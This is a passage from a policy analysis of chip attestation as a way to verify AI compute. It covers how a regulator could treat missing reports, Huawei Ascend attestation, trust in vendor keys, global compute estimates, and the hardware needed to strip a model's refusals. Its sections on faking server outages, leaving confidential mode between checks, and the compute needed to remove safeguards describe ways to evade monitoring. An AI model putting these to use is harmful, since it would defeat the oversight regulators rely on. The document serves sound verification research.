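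So the rule misses most of the people who lawfully control a frontier model. If a lab rented GPUs from a foreign neocloud, those chips would be enrolled, but NVIDIA and the export agency would learn where the chips were, not that the lab had used them to alter a model. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise describes the records as material for export audits. The requirement does show that a chip vendor can make enrolment a condition of doing business. A government could ask for the same condition in sales to AI labs and choose a different verifier.

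### When does a missing report mean something?

A regulator can ask an operator why a listed chip has stopped reporting, but the reason is often innocent. Servers break, technicians replace parts, and administrators restart machines to install updates.

In this example, an operator has 10,000 listed chips in 1,250 servers of eight, and one per cent of the chips are down for ordinary maintenance at each daily check. The one per cent rate is illustrative, and the table shows the result at other rates.

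| Chips down at each check | Missed reports per day | Missed reports per year | Servers down at each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 18,250 | About 6 |
| 1% | 100 | 36,500 | 12 or 13 |
| 3% | 300 | 109,500 | 37 or 38 |

At one per cent, 100 reports would be missing on an average day even if nobody cheated. Many would concern the same few machines. If a whole server goes down at once and stays down for two days on average, there would be about six new outages a day, or 2,300 a year. A regulator with a small staff could read a short explanation of each outage but could not visit every affected server.

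The daily total of servers down would not reveal a small deception. If servers fail independently, that total would typically vary between about 9 and 16. An operator who took one working server out of the scheme and recorded it as broken would change the total by less than its ordinary variation. The regulator would have to look at individual chips, for example at how long each one had gone without reporting and how often that had happened before.

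The regulator could reduce its work by setting a deadline and investigating only gaps longer than three days. Eight H100s running at full speed for three days can perform about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/500 of the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. This deadline might therefore be acceptable in a scheme meant to catch large training runs. A scheme meant to catch fine-tuning would need a much shorter deadline, so the regulator would have to investigate many more innocent gaps.

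Random inspections would help against repeated cheating. If inspectors visited five per cent of outages, or about 115 a year, they would have a five per cent chance of visiting any particular false outage, but a 40 per cent chance of visiting at least one of ten. Finding a supposedly broken server running would be strong evidence of cheating. Such visits are practical on some scale, since NVIDIA already visits customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are where they should be.

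If a chip leaves the scheme for six hours a day, a daily check at a fixed hour may never find it absent. A daily check at a random time would have an 87 per cent chance of finding it absent at least once in a week, but the regulator would still have to tell that gap apart from the hundred or so innocent ones each day.

Confidential mode could provide better evidence than separate daily reports. When a protected job starts, the GPU and the driver agree on secret keys. According to NVIDIA, the GPU must reset before they can agree on new ones. Changing modes also requires a reset. A verifier could therefore ask measured software in the protected area to show that the previous day's session was still running, which would mean the GPU had not left confidential mode in the meantime. Legitimate restarts would also end the session, so the regulator would still have gaps to investigate, but a chip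 could no longer leave confidential mode and return between two passing reports without creating a gap.

This check covers only the chips on the list. If the same operator also had 1,000 unlisted chips, the regulator would still expect 10,000 reports a day, receive about 9,900 and ask about the other 100. It would need other evidence, such as a register of chip sales, to learn that the extra 1,000 exist.

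## Can Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators attest, and would anyone else believe them?

A complete register of NVIDIA's sales would still leave out the accelerators that Chinese companies design, the best known of which are Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei calls them neural processing units (NPUs), but they do the same kind of work as NVIDIA's GPUs. At least one older Ascend chip has the hardware for attestation, and Huawei researchers have made it work in a prototype. Huawei also advertises attestation for Ascend chips in general, but its product documents do not show that the large chips in Chinese data centres can send an attestation report to an outsider. If they can, a foreign government would still have to decide whether to believe a report signed with a Huawei key.

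### The Zurich prototype

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) describe the prototype in *ASCEND-CC*, a project of Huawei's research centre in Zurich and the university ETH Zurich. They changed the firmware and supporting software of an Ascend 910A, a training and inference chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, but not its hardware. *GUARDAIN*, a later version of the work, puts the change at about 2,000 lines of code.

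Huawei writes a secret key into the chip during manufacture, and a security module on the chip protects it. At start-up, the chip checks that Huawei signed its firmware and records a measurement of it. The model owner and the data owner, who may not trust each other or the cloud company, each agree on a fresh secret key with the chip. During this exchange, the chip sends them a signed record of its firmware, so they can refuse the chip if the firmware is old or altered. They then send the chip the encrypted model and data.

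The cloud company's host computer sends these encrypted files to the chip with a command to run the model. Before decrypting anything, the chip blocks the host's access to the part of the chip's memory that holds the files.

The next step is task attestation. An AI model runs as a long series of small programs, such as one that multiplies two matrices, and a dishonest host could add a program that copies out the weights. The chip therefore checks the programs' code and order against cryptographic tags from the owners of the model and the data. If anything differs, the chip stops. Otherwise it decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts the answer before letting the host read that memory again.

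The Ascend prototype goes further than NVIDIA's attestation because it does not need a trusted host processor and because the accelerator itself checks the model's code as well as its own firmware.

However, the design protects the model's owner, who is the party to be checked here. The owner can make new tags for an altered model at any time, and the chip will accept them. A regulator would learn which model was running only if it held one of the keys or had to approve the tags in advance, and Dhar and colleagues do not propose either. They also acknowledge that the system does not stop a program from overwriting the model during training. They see little harm in this because an owner would not want to corrupt their own model, but an owner who wanted to train away the model's refusals would have a reason to overwrite it.

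The prototype also leaves out much of what would make an attestation report credible to an outsider. Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider already has a certificate system for confirming that a key belongs to a genuine chip. A customer might accept the provider's system, but a regulator investigating that provider could not.

### What the prototype did not test

The protection slows a single chip very little. Dhar and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.91 per cent on GPT-Neo-125M, a very small language model, and 0.028 per cent on Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The larger model probably slows by a smaller percentage because the chip encrypts about the same amount of text but does far more arithmetic. These figures can't be compared directly with the much larger slowdowns on H100s, because the Ascend chip handled only one request at a time.

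The 2024 tests covered only inference, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. *GUARDAIN* adds tests of training, which showed a slowdown of 0.16 per cent on a language model of 162 million parameters and almost none on an image classifier. Neither version covers side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

The system's main limit is that it protects only one chip at a time. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 take up about 147 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, so they would need at least five 910A chips. The chips would have to encrypt everything they sent each other. In the prototype, general-purpose cores on the chip encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, and less for large amounts of data, while the link between 910A chips can carry 60 gigabytes per second. Dhar and colleagues conclude that splitting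 a model across chips would require dedicated encryption hardware, so a firmware update would not be enough for large models.

For small models, the 910A still looks easier to upgrade than NVIDIA's V100. It has the factory key that the V100 lacks, so Huawei could in principle add attestation to chips it has already sold. Customers could not add it themselves, because the chip accepts only firmware that Huawei has signed.

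### What Huawei offers its customers

In a September 2025 security white paper, Huawei (2025) states that Ascend chips have built-in roots of trust, secure boot and remote attestation, which lets a chip report its identity and security status. It also describes an "NPU TEE", a protected area on the chip that keeps weights and data from the host's administrator during inference, training and fine-tuning.

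Huawei makes these claims about Ascend chips in general, not a particular model. The white paper also includes a notice that some of the features it describes may not be part of what a customer buys. Huawei plans to extend the protected area across a whole cluster but has not yet done so.

The best evidence of real use is Celia, Huawei's phone assistant. According to Huawei, when a phone cannot handle a request, Celia sends it to the cloud, where the models run inside the Ascend protected area. The phone's data goes only to machines that pass attestation. But Huawei says that check relies on a TPM, a standard security chip in the server, so Celia does not show that a remote verifier can use a report from the Ascend chip itself.

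Huawei's product documents, which cover confidential computing on its Kunpeng server processors, describe something more modest. According to the *Change Description* for version 25.3.0 of the Kunpeng software, a confidential virtual machine can use a single Ascend 310P, a smaller chip for inference. The *Feature Updates* for version 26.0.RC1 add inference on a single Ascend card inside a confidential container. Neither update offers training or the use of several cards together.

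Even this support does not show that the Ascend chip can attest. Huawei's CoDA method connects an accelerator to a confidential virtual machine even if the accelerator has no confidential computing of its own. The Kunpeng processor protects the connection and stops other software on the host from using it. The processor can also produce evidence about itself. Huawei's *Measurement Startup* explains that the processor's security module measures the firmware at start-up, and the processor combines this with a measurement of the virtual machine. A verifier could therefore receive a valid report without any evidence from the accelerator that did the work.

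The newer Kunpeng 950 leaves it unclear whether Ascend chips can attest. Its security software offers remote attestation for confidential virtual machines and the platform they run on, according to Huawei's *Introduction* to the software. Huawei's *Specifications* list certain network cards, storage drives and encryption hardware as the devices these virtual machines can use, but no Ascend chip.

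A verifier should therefore treat attestation on Huawei's large Ascend chips as advertised but unproven. Huawei could resolve most of the doubt by publishing a list of supported chips, a sample report and the certificates needed to check it, as NVIDIA does for some of its GPUs.

Less information is available about other Chinese designs. Hygon sells server processors that support confidential virtual machines and attestation, but it is unclear whether its AI accelerators, or Cambricon's, can produce their own attestation reports. Some Chinese companies use foreign hardware for attestation. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, updated in March 2026, describes a service that combines Intel's TDX with a GPU that can attest and uses NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs.

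### Whose keys would a verifier trust?

Alibaba's customers rely on two American companies, Intel and NVIDIA, to protect their data from Alibaba, which is Chinese. This is reasonable, since neither Intel nor NVIDIA has an obvious motive to help Alibaba read that data. An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip and controls its keys, and the verifier also has to consider whether that company would lie for this particular operator.

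Suppose an American verifier wants to check a Chinese government laboratory with 10,000 Ascend chips. Huawei could certify keys for chips that do not exist, keep copies of the keys it puts into real chips, or sign firmware that reports false measurements. If the Chinese government ordered any of this, the verifier would receive reports that passed every cryptographic check. A Chinese verifier would have the same problem with reports from NVIDIA chips in an American government laboratory.

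The same American verifier might reasonably give more weight to reports from Ascend chips in a third country, because Huawei would have less reason to risk its reputation for a private data centre there than for its own government. Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

A Chinese regulator could order Huawei to show how it guards its keys, which would make Huawei's attestation easier to trust within China. But Huawei also develops AI models, so in a check of those models it would be vouching for itself, as Google would if it added attestation to its TPUs.

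Companies with no interest in treaties also dislike depending on a chip vendor. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software, asks whether businesses could use the security features of Intel and AMD processors without relying entirely on the vendor's root of trust (CNCF, 2025).

A verifier could remove part of this dependence by keeping its own list of keys. Inspectors would visit a data centre, ask each chip to sign a fresh random number, and record the public key that matches the signature. The vendor could then no longer add imaginary chips to the scheme. But a vendor that kept copies of the private keys could still sign false reports for the real chips. The inspectors also could not tell from a signature whether the chip's circuits had measured its firmware accurately.

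Huawei plans a "distributed" root of trust, which would spread keys and measurements over several devices so that a fault or break-in at one would not compromise a whole cluster. A foreign verifier would gain little from this if Huawei made all the devices. It would gain more if rival parties each supplied one of the devices and a valid report needed all of their signatures, although any party could then block reports.

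### The dispute over the H20

Another concern, besides false reports, is that the maker of a foreign chip could use it to spy on the chip's owner or could switch it off. China's cyber regulator raised this in the summer of 2025 at a meeting it held with NVIDIA about the H20, the company's GPU for the Chinese market.

The regulator spoke of "serious security issues", according to press coverage quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control them.

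The public evidence for the accusation was thin. According to coverage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, Paul Triolo, a China technology expert at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, doubted that NVIDIA had deliberately built in a backdoor and said the announcement lacked detail. Other commenters pointed out that metal racks and buildings tend to block satellite signals, which makes location tracking difficult, and that a shutdown command cannot reach a chip if the data centre blocks outside connections.

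One commenter noted that a chip could instead need regular encrypted permission to keep working, but that the owner would easily notice. Governance researchers have openly proposed much the same thing to make hidden clusters useless. A Chinese buyer could see such a licence as the shutdown switch that the regulator complained about.

The H20 also supports confidential computing, so the regulator objected to a chip that can attest. If China distrusts the chip, it has little reason to accept the chip's reports about American data centres.

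NVIDIA's new rule that GPU rental companies outside the US must run its location-checking software has probably made the problem worse. It gives Chinese officials who want to argue that NVIDIA's security features serve American export policy a much better example. The software does not prove the regulator right about the H20, because the rental companies install it themselves and it is therefore not a hidden backdoor.

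### Designs that both sides could inspect

A commenter on Schneier's post suggested grinding down a random sample of chips layer by layer and looking for differences from chips known to be good. This could reveal tampering that happened after NVIDIA designed the chips. It would not help a verifier who distrusts NVIDIA, because every chip might contain the same hidden circuit, leaving no good chip for comparison.

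Baker and colleagues propose that engineers develop open-source circuits for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, which outsiders would examine closely. Chipmakers would build these circuits into leading AI chips, and inspectors would scan finished chips to check whether the layout matched the published design.

This would address both fears, because the operator could check for hidden controls and the verifier could check that the chip measures its firmware accurately. But Baker and colleagues list all these steps as open challenges, and they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for verification that relies on the chip. Someone would also have to supervise key creation at the factory, because even a chip that matches its design exactly offers no protection if the vendor has kept the private key.

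If a scan destroys the chip, inspectors can check only a sample. The table gives their chance of finding at least one altered chip in a cluster of 100,000, assuming that they choose chips at random and that a scan always reveals an alteration.

| Altered chips in the cluster | 100 scans | 300 scans | 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 10% | 26% | 63% |
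| 10 (0.01%) | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Sampling would work well against a backdoor in every unit of a product, which is what the Chinese regulator alleged, because a single scan would find it. But it would work badly against an operator who had a few special chips made for a small secret job. If only ten of 100,000 chips were special, inspectors could destroy 1,000 and still have a 90 per cent chance of missing all ten.

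Open designs would also not help with chips already in use. Baker and colleagues warn that verification through on-chip features may require replacing insecure AI chips. For existing hardware, they propose instead separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined.

### How much can Ascend chips do?

These problems matter more because Ascend chips are powerful enough for serious AI work. The Ascend 910C, which Huawei introduced in 2025, performs up to 800 trillion FLOP per second in a common 16-bit format, about the same as an H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. It is well behind NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

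Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system contains 384 Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales* lists each chip at 780 trillion FLOP per second, so the whole system can perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly as many as 300 H100s. At full speed, one system would reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 39 days.

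Real training jobs never reach full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. According to its 2025 technical reports, Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips and used just over half of their theoretical capacity. It trained the larger Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 chips at 30 per cent of capacity. That model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, which saves arithmetic but requires more communication between chips. At 30 per cent of capacity, the CloudMatrix system would take a little over four months to reach the threshold.

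Ascend chips can also train other companies' models. VeOmni, an open-source training program, has supported the chips since December 2025. VeOmni's *Get Started with Ascend NPU* lists the 8-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of the Qwen3 language model among the supported models. A small team can therefore start fine-tuning with existing software instead of adapting a training program to the chips.

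Chinese developers nevertheless prefer NVIDIA for their largest training jobs. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek still trained their models largely on NVIDIA chips but relied more on domestic chips to run them. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. A verifier could not assume that such a site did only inference, because the same chips could be used for fine-tuning if suitable software was available, and a small job would occupy a tiny fraction of them.

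Fewer developers also use Huawei's software than NVIDIA's. David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, said its AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Someone who wanted to alter a model on Ascend would have fewer ready-made tools and fewer people to ask. That would inconvenience a small team, but it would hardly hinder a government or a company that already runs its models on the chips.

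Wang also announced the next generation in September 2026. Huawei will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, and it plans to follow them with the 970 in 2028. The Straits Times reported that each generation is meant to have twice the computing power of the one before.

Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. The shortage limits how quickly Ascend hardware can spread, but it also leaves customers with little leverage to insist on better attestation. The Chinese government would be better placed to do so.

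Outsiders also know little about where the chips have gone. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, which are groups of closely linked AI chips, to over 370 customers. AsiaOne reported that Wang did not name the customers or say how many chips a supernode can hold.

The launch dates leave little time for a jointly inspected design. The 960DT is due in early 2027, so its circuits are almost certainly final, and the open designs that Baker and colleagues want do not yet exist. The 970 may also launch too soon to use them. Unless Huawei publishes much more about the security hardware it already has, foreign verifiers will probably still have to treat Ascend chips as uncovered hardware in 2028.

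## How much computing power lies outside attestation?

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the best public estimate, which comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip sales. Huawei's Ascend chips made up only about 4 per cent of that. Roughly a third of the total was in chips for which there is no good evidence of working attestation. Most of the rest could probably attest, but very little of it was sending reports to an outside verifier.

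### Three totals for one stock

Published totals range from 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, partly because they describe different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a total of "more than 15 million", which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. Epoch's detailed table from the end of that month adds up to 18.1 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites 20.2 million from Epoch's later work on who owns the chips.

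Epoch AI also changed its models. In late January it raised its estimate of the computing power in Google's TPUs by 36 per cent. In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed the number. Applying that cut to the January table removes about 740,000 H100-equivalents and leaves 17.3 million.

The January table covers NVIDIA chips up to 26 October 2025, TPUs up to 2 November and AMD chips up to the end of September. If NVIDIA and Google kept selling or installing chips at October's daily rate, and AMD matched its third-quarter figure in the fourth, the rest of the year would add about 2.6 million. The total would then be 19.9 million, close to the later figure of 20.2 million.

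Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million "chips", but the figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Physical chips and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse because their totals happen to be similar. The corrected January table gives 19.6 million physical chips. For a single product, the two units can differ widely: in Epoch's data, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an A100 as about 0.32.

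These conversions compare the chips' advertised peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so they are a poor guide to how well a chip performs on a real job. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its estimates are most certain for NVIDIA and least certain for Amazon.

### Which chips hold the computing power?

The table breaks down the corrected January total by chip family. The last column applies the evidence on attestation from the earlier sections. The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

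| Chip family | Chips, millions | H100-equivalents, millions | Share of computing power | Can it attest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5 | 6.4 | 37% | Probably, but NVIDIA's lists omit some products |
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 5.9 | 4.6 | 27% | Yes |
| Google TPU | 5.7 | 3.1 | 18% | Unknown |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7% | Unknown |
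| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% | Unknown |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4% | Advertised but unproven |
| NVIDIA A100 and A800 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2% | Not through NVIDIA's current service |
| Total | 19.6 | 17.3 | 100% | |

Only the last family, with 2 per cent of the computing power, definitely falls short of what NVIDIA's service requires. Another 34 per cent, or 6.0 million H100-equivalents, is in chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Some of these chips may be capable of attestation, but until their makers show how, a verifier has to treat both groups, 6.3 million H100-equivalents in total, as uncovered.

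Google could change this figure more than any other company because it owns the most computing power, and most of that is in TPUs, whose attestation features are unknown. Epoch estimates that TPUs provided almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Blackwell is the other large uncertainty. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that most B200s go into GB200 systems, and NVIDIA's list for confidential containers omits both those systems and the B300. A strict count of chips capable of attestation would therefore include all of Hopper, which is 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and only a small part of Blackwell. A generous count would include all of both generations, or 11.1 million. The generous count is probably closer, because NVIDIA's monitoring service attests Blackwell GPUs and the B300 has a hardware root of trust.

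NVIDIA's statements roughly support the sales figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China. You et al. had estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. If Huang's Blackwell figure is right, the generous count should be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents higher.

Epoch AI's count leaves out several kinds of chip, nearly all of which lack documented attestation. Its NVIDIA data start in 2022, so they miss every V100 and the A100s from 2020 and 2021. You et al. round sales of the L40 down to zero and exclude gaming cards. The count also omits Meta's own MTIA chips, although Epoch AI mentions that Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of them. Cambricon's chips were missing from the January table, but Epoch AI has since added them. The true share of chips capable of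 attestation is therefore probably lower than the table shows.

### How much is in China?

Epoch credits Chinese companies with 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5 per cent of the world total. Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 of these and official NVIDIA sales since 2022 for about 400,000. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced another 15.7 million to named owners outside China, which leaves 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners.

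China's figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates separately at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Including them raises China's total to between 1.4 and 2.7 million. The world total stays the same because it already counts these chips as NVIDIA sales. Epoch assumes that none of them came from NVIDIA's largest customers, so most are probably among the 3.36 million.

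ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* uses a different method. It estimates how much AI work China does, then calculates that this work would take 2.8 million chips.

1. Chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and other uses of finished models need 237,000 H100-equivalents running all the time.
2. Chips in service are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so this work needs 431,000.
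3. Training needs another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20 per cent gives 2.8 million.

The last step multiplies the answer by five because it assumes that only 20 per cent of the chips are working, a figure ChinaTalk admits is contested. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent it would be 1.9 million. At 50 per cent it would be 1.1 million, which is Epoch's figure. The demand estimate is therefore compatible with almost any plausible stock of chips.

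ChinaTalk also published a supply count of about 2.7 million. Its agreement with Epoch's estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk includes computing power that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, while Epoch assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Epoch's approach is more useful for attestation, because the owner usually decides whether a chip is enabled and enrolled.

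Whichever total is right, China has at least 700,000 H100-equivalents in Ascend chips that a foreign verifier would not trust. If smuggled Hopper and Blackwell GPUs make up most of the rest of China's total, many of the chips in China can attest, but their owners have an obvious reason not to enrol them.

### Gaming cards

Gaming cards need a separate, much rougher estimate. Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, or about a third of an H100 per card. Epoch does not count these cards, so the card numbers below are only illustrative.

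| High-end gaming cards in use | H100-equivalents | Compared with all A100s and A800s sold since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 330,000 | About the same |
| 5 million | 1.65 million | 5 times as much |
| 10 million | 3.3 million | 10 times as much |

One million high-end gaming cards would have as much computing power as all the A100s and A800s in Epoch's data combined. A rule that covered old data-centre chips but not gaming cards could therefore miss the larger share of the computing power outside attestation.

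But a single gaming card with a third of an H100's computing power is of little use to somebody with a frontier model. These cards belong to a very large number of people, and linking many cards for one job is slow and awkward. They matter more when one buyer has a few dozen or a few hundred in one place. A purchase of that size could pass for one by a film studio, a university department or an internet café.

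### From capable to enrolled

On a generous count, chips capable of attestation total 11.1 million H100-equivalents, or 64 per cent of the 17.3 million in the corrected January table. Applying the other two conditions makes the covered total much smaller.

| Condition | H100-equivalents | Share of 17.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, generous count | 11.1 million | 64% |
| Capable, Hopper only | 4.6 million | 27% |
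| Capable and enabled | Unknown | Unknown |
| Enrolled in NVIDIA's own service | Perhaps 250,000 | 1.4% |
| Enrolled with a regulator | Probably close to none | About 0% |

There is no usable figure for how many chips have confidential mode enabled. Epoch's data cover sales, not the mode each chip runs in, and NVIDIA's technical documents on the mode do not include the number of customers who use it. Because the mode is normally off and slows some work, probably only a small fraction of capable chips have it on. If one in ten did, that would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 6 per cent of the stock. Blackwell GPUs complicate the estimate because they can probably sign a report about their firmware with the mode off.

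The enrolment figure comes from NVIDIA's announcement in November 2026 that more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs were in Fleet Intelligence. If all of them were B200s, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Any newer Rubin GPUs among them would raise that number, and any Hopper GPUs, which the service does not attest, would lower it. The 1.4 per cent is also too high because it compares a count from late 2026 with the stock in autumn 2025.

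A rough estimate suggests that NVIDIA's new requirement for foreign GPU rental companies could enrol several times as many chips as voluntary sign-up has. Epoch reports that "sovereign AI" projects, many of which belong to such companies, brought in 15 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in 2025. Fifteen per cent of all NVIDIA computing power at the end of that year would be about 2 million H100-equivalents. The estimate is rough because sovereign AI projects and foreign rental companies only partly overlap.

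Those reports would still go to NVIDIA, so the last row of the table would not change.

### How quickly do old chips stop mattering?

Old chips lose their share of computing power mainly because chip companies sell so many new ones. The share after *t* years is

share = *s* × ((1 − *r*) / *g*)^*t*

where *s* is the old chips' share today, *r* is the fraction of them that owners retire each year, and *g* is the factor by which the total stock grows each year.

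Epoch estimates that the stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. You et al. put a chip's working life at three to six years, so a retirement rate of 20 per cent a year is a reasonable middle assumption. The A100s and A800s in Epoch's data have the computing power of about 320,000 H100s. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, so this example assumes that all these A100s and A800s were still working at the end of 2025.

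| Date | A100s and A800s, in H100-equivalents | Total stock | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 320,000 | 20 million | 1.6% |
| End of 2026 | 256,000 | 67 million | 0.4% |
| End of 2027 | 205,000 | 220 million | 0.1% |

Over two years, old chips' share of total computing power falls by a factor of 17, but the amount of computing power they provide falls by only 36 per cent. The totals for 2026 and 2027 are extrapolated from the trend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, still used figures from December 2025.

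The same thing has already happened to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100. In an older Epoch AI series that covers only NVIDIA, Ampere's share of the total computing power of NVIDIA chips fell from 87 per cent at the end of 2022 to 21 per cent two years later. Ampere's computing power rose over the same period, from 7.4 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, because owners added more Ampere chips than they retired. Its share fell because Hopper grew much faster.

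That older series also suggests that the 320,000 may be too low. Its figure of 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100. Chips from 2020 and 2021 account for about 220,000 of the difference. The rest presumably comes from different assumptions about sales, since the newer data imply far fewer A100s in 2022 and 2023. The V100 generation adds another 80,000, so a fair range for NVIDIA's old data-centre chips is 300,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents.

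Retirement may also remove fewer chips than the formula assumes, because a cloud company that retires a GPU can sell it to someone who keeps using it. Owners are in no hurry to retire GPUs either. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave, a large GPU rental company, will retire no capacity in 2026 because demand for older GPUs is still strong.

### Why the share is a poor measure

A small share of the world's computing power can still be a lot of chips. Epoch counts 147,645 A100s for the first quarter of 2022, leaving out most of January. They equal 46,554 H100s in computing power, which was 0.23 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. A scheme that covered 99.7 per cent of that total could miss all of them.

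If owners had scrapped or enrolled 99 per cent of that batch, about 1,500 A100s would remain, equivalent to roughly 470 H100s. At full speed, they would take 25 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. Altering a finished model usually takes far less computing than that, and the next section estimates how much less.

The table shows how much computing power different levels of coverage would leave out. The second column uses Epoch's total for the end of 2025, and the third assumes that the stock grew 3.3-fold in 2026.

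| Share of computing power covered | Left out, end of 2025 | Left out, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 202,000 H100-equivalents | 667,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,200 | 66,700 |
| 99.99% | 2,020 | 6,670 |
| 99.999% | 202 | 667 |

Even the last row leaves 25 servers of eight H100s each in 2025 and 83 in 2026. The computing power outside attestation can also grow while its share of the total stays constant. At the end of 2024, chips other than NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell made up about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, or 35 per cent of the total, if Epoch's cut to Trainium2 applies evenly to both years. By autumn 2025 they made up 6.3 million, or 36 per cent.

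The share of computing power outside attestation is more informative for large training runs. Epoch estimates that a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so each run would need tens of thousands of H100-equivalents. Old A100s could supply that much computing power only if somebody collected them from many owners, which would be expensive and hard to hide. A verifier who had covered 99.9 per cent of the world's computing power could be fairly confident that nobody was secretly training a new frontier model on the rest, but could not rule out a small fine-tuning job.

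The person being checked also does not need access to the world's spare chips, because a frontier lab has plenty of its own. Epoch's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Just 0.1% of OpenAI's total is about 1,700 H100-equivalents, as much computing power as more than 200 servers with eight H100s each.

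OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of this hardware, so Microsoft, Amazon, Google or another cloud company would usually decide whether to enroll it. That could help a regulator, since the cloud company is at least a separate party with its own records. Google DeepMind's chips belong to its parent company, so the same people could control the model, the chips and the reports.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them. A regulator interested in altered models would need a count of the chips outside attestation that each holder of frontier weights could use without asking anyone else. Chips without a known owner would have to be listed separately and found through registers and searches.

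## How much hardware does removing a model's safeguards take?

Uncovered chips are a problem only if someone who holds a frontier model's weights can remove the model's safeguards on those chips. A few dozen old A100s are probably enough for simple removal of refusals in a few hours, even from a model with a trillion parameters. Retraining every weight of such a model takes about 200 A100s, mainly because of the memory required. Long reinforcement learning with repeated testing can take thousands of times more compute and would be hard to do on a small group of old chips.

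### What published experiments cost

Most of the public evidence concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone who downloads one is in much the same technical position as a lab leader, because both have the weights and can train them further.

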